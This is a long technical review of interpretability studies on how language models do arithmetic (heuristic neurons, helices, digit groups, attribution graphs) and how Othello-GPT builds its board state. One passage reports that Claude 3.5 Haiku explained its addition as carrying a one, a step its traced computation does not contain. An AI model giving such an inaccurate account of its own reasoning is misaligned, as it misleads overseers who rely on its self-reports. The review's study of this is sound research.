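If the labels are right, removing one rule's neurons should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums where that rule applies. For each rule, the researchers took 100 sums where it applied and 100 where it did not, then set the activations of all its neurons to zero. Accuracy on the sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on the other sums.

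The researchers give two reasons why two-thirds of the answers stayed correct. Other rules still support the right answer, as in the example above, and some neurons do not fire on every sum their rule covers, so they contributed nothing to those sums.

In the second experiment, the researchers took each sum a model had answered correctly, listed the rules that should apply given the two numbers and the result, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that belonged to other rules. The labels could therefore be used to predict which neurons a particular sum depends on, which is a harder test than showing that the neurons matter for arithmetic in general.

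But neither experiment excludes an algorithm spread over many neurons. Removing the neurons that respond most strongly to a given sum from a modular-addition network would probably also make it get that sum wrong. Showing that Llama3-8B has no compact procedure would require showing that no single formula covers its neurons, and the search for five families of rules was not designed to find such a formula.

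Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics had replaced some other method during training, as waves had replaced memorised answers in the modular-addition network. They analysed copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between step 23,000 of training, when its arithmetic first became reasonably good, and the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a sum's rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

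They consider a separate algorithm unlikely on this evidence, which does count against a second mechanism that could produce the answers without these neurons, at least on the sums the model got right. But the series starts only after the model had learned some arithmetic, so it could have used an earlier method and then lost it. The model is also weak, and a finding about how it got 4 per cent of subtractions right may not apply to Llama3-8B, which got 96 per cent right.

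### What the account says about mistakes

A good explanation of how the model adds should also explain when it fails. The researchers compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and tested two possible reasons for the mistakes. The sums it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which ruled out the first reason, that too few heuristics applied to them.

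The other possibility was that the neurons existed but contributed too little, either because they failed to fire or because their value vectors gave the correct answer weak support. To test this, the researchers added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer. The total was only slightly higher for the sums that the model got right, but they still consider weak support for the correct answer the main reason for the failures.

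This explains little about individual mistakes. The researchers do not say what share of errors the total could predict, and the slight difference between the two averages suggests that the share is small. The measure also leaves out support for competing answers. A model gives a wrong answer when some other token has a higher logit, which can happen even if the correct answer has its usual support. In the example above, a faulty neuron that added 0.6 points to 168 would raise it to 2.4, above 158, which would still have its full 2.3 points. The larger number of neurons on the wrong sums would fit this, since more neurons can also mean more support for wrong answers, but the comparison did not measure that support.

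Nobody has yet used the heuristics in Llama3-8B to make a prediction as specific as the one about the rule-list adder's mistakes on three-digit sums. For instance, if removing the neurons for a range produced answers with the right last digit but the wrong size, that would be strong evidence.

### Categories and tokens

Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the categories of rule. Their procedure can find only the kinds of rule that someone thought to include, which may not match the distinctions the network makes. The researchers could see no clear pattern in the activation plots of the 9 per cent of neurons without a label. Some of these neurons may follow rules that nobody has described.

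Their other caveat is that the carrying method works on single digits, while all four models read several digits as one token, so they cannot simply start with the last column. A model that reads one digit at a time might have learned something closer to the carrying method.

Some evidence suggests that single-digit tokens would not be enough. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) found that all the models in the study, whatever their tokenisation, relied on a one-digit lookahead when they added several numbers. A model that writes its answer from left to right must account for carries before it reaches the columns that produce them, and these models predicted the carry from the next column alone. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which are outside the lookahead. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry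 undecided only when its digits add up to 9, or about one time in ten. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so the next column leaves the carry undecided whenever its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng) reports a similar reliance on shortcuts in multiplication, where models first learn ones that use few input tokens and add more complicated ones later.

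### Symbols, words and code

The original study used bare arithmetic expressions, but most arithmetic in text has some other form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent right as symbols, 65 per cent as word problems and 97 per cent as code.

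For each form and operation, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, using 100 problems that the model had solved correctly. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms and tested this shared set on another 100 problems. First, they set all the other late-layer neurons to their averages. Drawing the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to preserve nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed larger sets. When they instead removed only the shared neurons, performance fell quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact in all these tests.

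*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes another study, in which Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions about hours, months and weekdays.

Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the additions and subtractions that the model had got wrong in symbolic form. It also corrected 80 to 85 per cent of multiplications, and about 90 per cent of divisions when the activations came from word problems. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

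They infer from this that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repairs show that the rest of the network can use these activations whatever form they came from, but they don't show where the failed run went wrong. The copied activations come from a run that had already worked out the right answer, and many of these neurons write that answer to the output. Copying them would therefore repair the sum even if the fault lay much earlier, for example in an attention head that failed to bring over one of the numbers.

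They also applied the matching procedure separately in each form, to see whether a shared neuron follows the same rules everywhere. The results for Llama-3-8B were mixed:

| Operation | Shared neurons | Neurons that matched a rule | Same rule families in all three forms | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
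| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is far above chance. Counting partial matches, the sets of families overlapped by 75 per cent on average between any two forms. Outside addition, though, only a fifth to a quarter of the neurons kept exactly the same families. Some of the changes may be trivial, since a neuron that scores 0.61 on a rule in one form and 0.59 in another gets the label only in the first. Even so, the study gives stronger support to the claim that the same neurons do the arithmetic in each form than to the claim that each neuron follows a fixed rule.

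### Comparing quantities with units

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m by the exact method, which is to convert both to the same unit. The experiments used seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and five sets of units, covering metric and imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units.

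They measured how close a comparison is with logarithms to base 10:

margin = (log of first number − log of second number) + (log of first unit − log of second unit)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96. A centimetre is a hundredth of a metre, so the unit difference is −2. The margin is therefore −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger. In tests with 5,000 comparisons, the models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate as it approached zero.

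A model that converted units exactly but with slightly noisy numbers would also make its mistakes on close comparisons. The researchers therefore used different sets of cues to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, and measured the share of the variation in preferences that each set explained on new examples. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the margin between the two quantities explained 0.690 of the variation over all examples, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 0.817. Among close comparisons, where one quantity is at most about 1.6 times the other, the margin explained 0.022 and the crude cues explained 0.763.

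The gap is striking, but the comparison was uneven because the two cues entered only as directions, while the margin entered as a continuous quantity. When the number difference and the unit difference also entered as continuous quantities, they explained only 0.063 of the variation in close comparisons. A fairer comparison would have used the direction of the margin, which is the correct answer itself. The models' many errors on close comparisons suggest that this would not have predicted their preferences well either. When two quantities in different units are nearly equal, the number cue and the unit cue must point in opposite directions, so a good fit from these two cues means that the model's preferences consistently follow one of them.

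Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations using distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the activation vector that correspond to a proposed variable, so that researchers can swap that variable between prompts. Suppose the model is comparing 7 m with 2 m. Researchers could insert the number difference from "300 m or 3 m", which is +2, and the unit difference from "5 cm or 5 km", which is −5. The sum is −3, so the model should choose the second quantity. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched the prediction in 88 to 96 per cent of such swaps, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Swapping variables that stood for the two quantities on a common scale produced the predicted answer less often.

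These swaps are good evidence that the model represents the two differences, but they do not favour heuristics over an exact rule. The researchers predicted each outcome by adding the two differences and checking the sign, which is the correct rule for comparing quantities, so a model that followed it exactly would also pass the test. The case for heuristics therefore depends on the errors and on the fit of the crude cues, and the researchers say their account does not single out one mechanism.

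All of these results are for models that answer immediately. When the researchers let a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B write out its working to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted units, but added that the second length was a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

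## Rival accounts of how language models add

Other researchers who studied addition in the same or closely related models describe it differently. One team finds that the models represent numbers as points on a helix. Another finds separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Researchers at Anthropic find that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, estimates the size of the answer along one path and computes its last digit along another. Either language models add in several ways, or these are partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

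### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that language models add using a version of the Clock, the algorithm from modular addition that places numbers on circles and adds their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. Pythia had scored only 30 per cent in the study of heuristic neurons, which used larger numbers and a different prompt.

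The researchers first looked at how GPT-J represents single numbers. A Fourier transform of its activations after the first layer showed waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Another part of the representation grew in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and the proposed formula combines one line with four circles:

vector for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

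C is a fitted matrix that turns these nine values into a full residual-stream vector. The researchers included the period of 100 because it was strong in the data and because people write numbers in base 10.

The researchers used patching to test whether the model uses this structure. If the model is working on 21 + 59, replacing its vector for 21 with its vector for 36 should raise the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. They then inserted various approximations of the replacement vector instead of the real one. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

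| Inserted vector | Rise in the logit of the answer |
|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine terms) | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial (nine terms) | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most, so they generally summarise the vectors well. On addition, the helix did better than the principal components and kept 86 per cent of the real vector's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers. The principal components did better on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that the models' representations of numbers contain more than a helix.

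For addition in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own token positions.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

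The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 fit a helix for a + b increasingly well, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to get 80 per cent of the prompts right. The researchers modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

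Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the MLPs turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but could not isolate that computation. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

This gap matters because the combining step would distinguish a Clock from a bag of heuristics. A bag of heuristics could also start from helices, since a rule such as "the first number ends in 6" needs only a position on the period-10 circle. It could also produce something like a helix. If some neurons record that the answer is odd, others that it ends in 5 and others that it is around 95, a helix for a + b will probably fit their combined output fairly well. The neuron fits also do not amount to a compact formula like the one for the modular-addition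 networks, since each neuron has 27 fitted constants of its own.

### Separate groups for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that models add digit by digit. ("Modular" refers to separate modules, not to remainders.) They mainly studied models that process a number such as 347 as a single token, so the input does not separate its digits.

They ran Llama3-8B on 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers and gave each neuron a Fisher score for each digit position:

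Fisher score = variation between digit pairs / variation within the same digit pair

The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all involve 7 + 1 in the units. A neuron that responds similarly to these three sums, and differently to sums with other units digits, gets a high score for the units position. Neurons that score above a chosen threshold form the group for that position.

The researchers then swapped one group's activations between two sums. In their example, the model is working on 347 + 231 (578) and receives the units group's activations from 261 + 512 (773). It answers 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773.

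Across 200 pairs of additions, Llama3-8B switched to the intended mixture in 51 per cent of swaps for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama3-70B, at 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. Some failed swaps still changed the answer. When the researchers swapped the tens group in Llama3-8B, the original answer lost 57 percentage points of probability on average and the intended mixture gained 23. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained about 8 points in total. The remaining 26 points or so went to numbers that no such mixture could produce.

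The groups are also very large, together containing an average of 60.3 per cent of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer of Llama3-8B. In the study of heuristic neurons, 1.5 per cent per layer was enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Many neurons in the groups may contribute little, because the Fisher score measures whether a neuron's activity varies with a digit, not whether the model needs the neuron. Even so, if the digits were thoroughly mixed in these layers, swapping so many neurons should have disturbed all three, so the successful swaps are good evidence that the model can change one digit of its answer without changing the others.

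A more serious limitation is that none of these sums involved a carry. Without carries, the tens digit of the answer depends only on the tens digits of the two numbers, so adding digit by digit gives the right answer. About 70 per cent of three-digit sums with random digits have a carry from the units or the tens.

Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. They took the units group's activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted them into 347 + 231. The answer would be 582 if the group also passed on the carry and 572 if it did not. The probability of answers like 572 rose most. The researchers conclude that some other mechanism probably handles carries, but they have not found it. The digit groups therefore don't fully explain most additions, including 36 + 59.

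### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, using attribution graphs built on an interpretable stand-in for the model. The graph for this sum has two main paths.

Along the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 activate features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn activate features for a sum near 92. Along the precise path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate an entry in what the researchers call a lookup table, and that entry activates features for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

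Neither path carries a one. The approximate path works with the full numbers, so its estimate already includes the ten from 6 + 9. But the estimate has to be within about five of the true sum, or combining it with the last digit will give the wrong answer.

The lookup entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, a period starts in minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicts that the period will end in minute 45. Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if it finds the year by adding the last digits.

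The entry handles only one pair of last digits, but the model uses it wherever that pair has to be added. It can also supply an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but in this context they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer for this version of the prompt and found the same features as before. In their view, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition through a separate process.

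In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class the model's use of a lookup table as a latent shortcut and treat its description of its method as incomplete rather than false. That seems too generous, because the model left out the lookup table and also reported a carrying step that does not appear in the graph. However, the graph covers only part of the computation, so it is not conclusive. Lindsey and colleagues say that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Asking a model how it adds will not settle which account is right.

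### 36 + 59 in all four accounts

In the table, the heuristic rules are invented examples of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues reported.

| Account | What the parts indicate | How the model reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons (Nikankin and colleagues) | Between 90 and 100; odd; divisible by 5 | 95 fits all the rules |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | A position on each of four circles and along a line | 95 has these positions |
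| Digit groups (Baeumel and colleagues) | Units 5; tens 8 | An unidentified mechanism adds the carry |
| Two paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Near 92; ends in 5 | 95 fits both |

Adding 36 and 59 by the helix account shows how much these accounts overlap. The helix account adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, an increase of 1 is a tenth of a turn, or 36°, so 36 is at 6 × 36° = 216° and 59 is at 9 × 36° = 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°.

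| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are about 95 |

The numbers 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 all lie at 180° on the period-10 circle, so saying that a number lies there is the same as saying that it ends in 5. Similarly, each tenth of the period-100 circle corresponds to one tens digit, and an approximate position on that circle still gives the approximate size of a two-digit answer.

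A heuristic neuron could therefore take its input from the helix. Suppose the input follows the wave cos(2π(a + b)/5). It is 1 when the sum is 95, 0.31 when the sum is 94 or 96, and −0.81 when the sum is 93 or 97. If the neuron fires only when its input exceeds 0.5, it fires for multiples of 5 and no other sums. The matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would correctly label it "result divisible by 5", and Kantamneni and Tegmark would, also correctly, fit a wave with period 5 to its input.

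Baeumel and colleagues similarly propose that heuristic neurons may be fragments of the digit groups in their account. In a small exploratory analysis of the highest-scoring neurons in each digit group, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999.

Range rules are harder to express in terms of the helix. A neuron that depends only on the period-100 circle and fires for results between 150 and 180 would also fire between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. If it fires for only one of these ranges, it must be using the helix's linear component, a wave with a longer period or something outside the helix.

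The models' mistakes also fit most of the accounts. Under the helix account, each candidate answer can be scored by adding the cosines of its angles from the correct answer on the four circles, weighted equally. The correct answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the period-100 circle. A little noise should therefore produce errors of exactly ten. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 per cent.

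A bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its last-digit rules were more reliable than its range rules, and so would Claude's two paths if the estimate were slightly off. Digit-by-digit addition with a missed carry would also give answers that are ten too low, but only for sums whose units add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among the GPT-J answers that were ten too low. This is evidence against missed carries as the cause in GPT-J, but it does not distinguish between the other accounts.

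### Neurons that add on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) connects single neurons directly to the helix. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. The researchers had expected it to move six places around a circle, because it represents the months on a circle with twelve positions.

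They tested this by copying activations between tasks. When they copied the activations that hold the sum from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. The model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activations revealed the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases.

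The addition depends heavily on the 28 shared neurons, which make up 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent on sums of two numbers up to 100. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. For 18 + 4, for instance, multiplying each period-5 neuron's value vector by the neuron's activation and adding the results gives a vector that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

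Two of the neurons form the group with period 2. One responds to odd sums and the other to even sums, and they push the answer in opposite directions. Removing both neurons shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Each of these neurons is a heuristic, and together they form one circle of the helix.

Feucht and colleagues partly explain how the model combines the two numbers. Each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B takes two readings from the residual stream and multiplies them, as the angle-addition identities require. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number to be added. In one neuron, for example, one reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder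 of 1 after division by 5. In ordinary addition, however, both readings respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, and the study does not give a formula for how these neurons produce the sum.

Twenty-eight neurons are too few to store a table with one neuron for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so each neuron has to handle many pairs, as it would in a Clock. But the rest of the network was intact in these tests, so the 28 neurons do not replace the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept across the later layers of Llama3-8B. The drop to 86 per cent came mostly from sums of two large numbers, and the researchers think they may have missed neurons with longer periods.

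### What remains in dispute

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models generally produce answers through coalitions of parallel mechanisms. They read Claude's two paths as parts of one "coalitional computation", in which only the two together can determine the answer, 95. They likewise describe the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B as parallel computations that are ambiguous alone, and also call them a general and reliable algorithm.

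On this view, finding many partial contributions does not show that a model lacks an algorithm. The small modular-addition networks showed that this is correct. But an algorithm also needs a compact description that holds throughout its domain. The 28 neurons come closer to meeting this requirement than the full set of heuristic neurons does, but tests on one model with numbers up to 100 do not justify the phrase "general and reliable".

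Both descriptions may apply to the same model, which might add with a fairly compact procedure and then read out the answer with a large collection of rules. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum appears in layer 18, a little past the middle of the network. Most of the heuristic neurons in the closely related Llama3-8B are in later layers, so many of them may be turning a finished sum into a token instead of doing the addition. This would explain how a neuron can respond to a property of the result. Findings from GPT-J give this some support, since its late neurons promote answers at regular intervals, but in patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not describe with simple waves.

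One could test this by changing the model's representation of the sum just after layer 18. For 36 + 59, turning every circle forward by the angle that corresponds to adding one should change 95 to 96. If the later neurons depend only on the circles, those labelled "ends in 6" should now fire, and the same turn should add one to every other sum. If they instead compute their conditions from the two original numbers, they should still respond as though the sum were 95. Feucht and colleagues did move the circles to chosen positions, and the model's answers generally changed to match. But they had to make the inserted signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They did not report what happened to individual heuristic neurons.

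In a different experiment, researchers could remove the entry for 6 and 9 and then test all 100 pairs of last digits to see whether Claude 3.5 Haiku really has a lookup table. If the model stores separate entries, it should get worse only at sums with those last digits, as in the rule-list program. If it adds on circles, no part should serve only one pair. Researchers would have to make the removal in the model's own neurons as well as in the stand-in, because training the stand-in favours features that are rarely active. This could break a continuous wave into separate entries that the model itself does not have.

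The carry test could also show whether the model uses separate digit groups or an estimate of size. When the researchers inserted the units activations from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the second number's units digit in effect rose from 1 to 5. If the rest of the network supplies an estimate near 578, the answer should be 582, the closest number ending in 2. If it supplies a fixed tens digit of 7, the answer should be 572. The reported preference for answers like 572 therefore favours separate digits, or ranges with sharp edges such as 570 to 579. But the 200 pairs in the test involved rises of different sizes, and for a large rise both accounts give the same answer. A rise from 1 to 8, for example, makes the last digit 5, and 575 is closer to 578 than 585 is. With an estimate of size, the model should include the carry for rises of less than five and drop it for rises of more than five, whereas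 with separate digit groups it should always drop the carry. The published results do not separate small rises from large ones.

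## Othello, where local rules compute a board state

Unlike an addition prompt, which gives both numbers, a list of moves in a board game doesn't show where the pieces are. A player has to work that out from the moves. A network that predicts legal moves from such lists might therefore build an internal representation of the board. Researchers have studied whether networks do this, and how, most closely in Othello.

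### A network trained on lists of moves

Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with rows A to H from the top and columns 1 to 8. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs change colour. If black opens on C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play only on C4, C6 or E6. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it is not enough to know its current colour.

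*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of such games by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board. An ordinary program needs only these to find the legal moves. It updates the board after every move and then checks each empty square. This short procedure is an algorithm in the sense used here.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate token, and nothing in the tokens showed that C4 lies below B4. The network never received the board or the rules. In games it had not seen, its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17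 per cent of the time.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent. Memorised sequences therefore cannot explain its accuracy, but heuristics still could, because a rule about a few neighbouring squares works just as well after an unfamiliar opening.

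### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the trained network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got 26.2 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply working out the board from traces of the moves.

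They also tested whether the network uses this board. They picked a square, changed the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour there, and let the network finish its prediction. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's highest-ranked moves. Each wrong move counts as two errors, because an illegal move has taken the place of a legal one. In 1,000 cases with boards that can arise in play, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, with boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have stored answers for those boards, so its predictions must depend on information it can recombine square by square.

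Li and colleagues' conclusion that the board representation was essentially non-linear depended on their having trained probes to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were right about 99.5 per cent of the time in the last layers, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black before black's moves and to white before white's, so no single linear probe for black can fit both cases.

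Editing the board also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues found another direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it also changed the predicted moves, but less reliably.

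But the board state does not fully explain the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network increasingly ranked the legal moves highest at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares became readable. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal board state still changed its predictions as intended in this part of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers therefore suggested that several circuits predict legal moves in parallel.

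*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. After only 20,000 of those games, 24 to 42 per cent of their predictions were illegal. When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of their answers were wrong. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the difficulty of planning ahead, but legal play needs no planning. A legal first move leads to another legal position, so asking for two moves should only about double the error rate. The jump may have more to do with how the researchers prompted or scored the models.

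Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, instead of training probes. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy even without paired examples, and consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies. That seems doubtful, because the final layer determines the predictions, and accurate models could have similar final layers simply because they must all predict the same legal moves. The edits by Li and Nanda's teams are more direct evidence, because changing the internal board changed the predictions to match. Researchers have examined a separate question, whether a model would also rely on its board when learning a new task, in tests that included taxi routes and planetary orbits.

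### One rule for one column

None of this explains how the network computes the board from the moves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suggested that many early circuits together compute the board and many later ones use it. In July 2024, four researchers in a training programme under Nanda published an interim report on both processes. Their best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

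Deciding whether a square is empty is easy, because a square stays occupied once it has been played. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from the same project, describes attention heads in the first layer that pass on information about which squares players have already used. Deciding who owns a disc is harder, because any later move might have flipped it.

A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one ownership decision through the network. The eight layers have the numbers 0 to 7. In the fifth or sixth move of one game, the probe could not tell who owned C4 after layer 0, but read it correctly as "yours" after layer 1. One neuron in layer 1 accounted for much of the change. It appears to follow this rule:

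If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

The player who has just moved is now the opponent, so the new disc on A4 is "yours". A move there often traps discs on B4 and C4 against another on D4, which turns the whole column "yours". But a player may also choose A4 to trap discs along the row or a diagonal, and then the column may not change at all. The note checks the rule in 50 games:

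| B4 and C4 after a move on A4 | Games | Neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yours" | 37 | Fires | Correct for B4 and C4 |
| At least one empty | 6 | Stays silent | Correctly makes no change |
| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Fires | Wrong at first |

In the seven games where the neuron misfired, the probe read the right owner by layer 4, so later parts of the network had corrected the mistake.

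The note also explains what keeps the neuron from firing when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information from the position where B4 was played to the position where A4 is played. If B4 has not been played, this information is missing, and a second neuron fires and suppresses the first. A similar check presumably exists for C4, but the note does not trace it.

This rule is a heuristic because it relabels discs without regard to who owns them and is sometimes wrong. It also applies to only one place on the board. But it accounts for only 20 to 25 per cent of the change in how the network represented C4 in that one game. The note's suggestion that hundreds of similar rules produce the rest of the board is explicitly a conjecture based on this example.

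The interim report adds some indirect evidence. When the team applied the probe layer by layer, the probe's reading of many squares switched back and forth between "mine" and "yours" before settling around layer 5. One would expect this if fallible rules were adding and removing support for each owner, but a general procedure that improved a rough first estimate could produce the same pattern.

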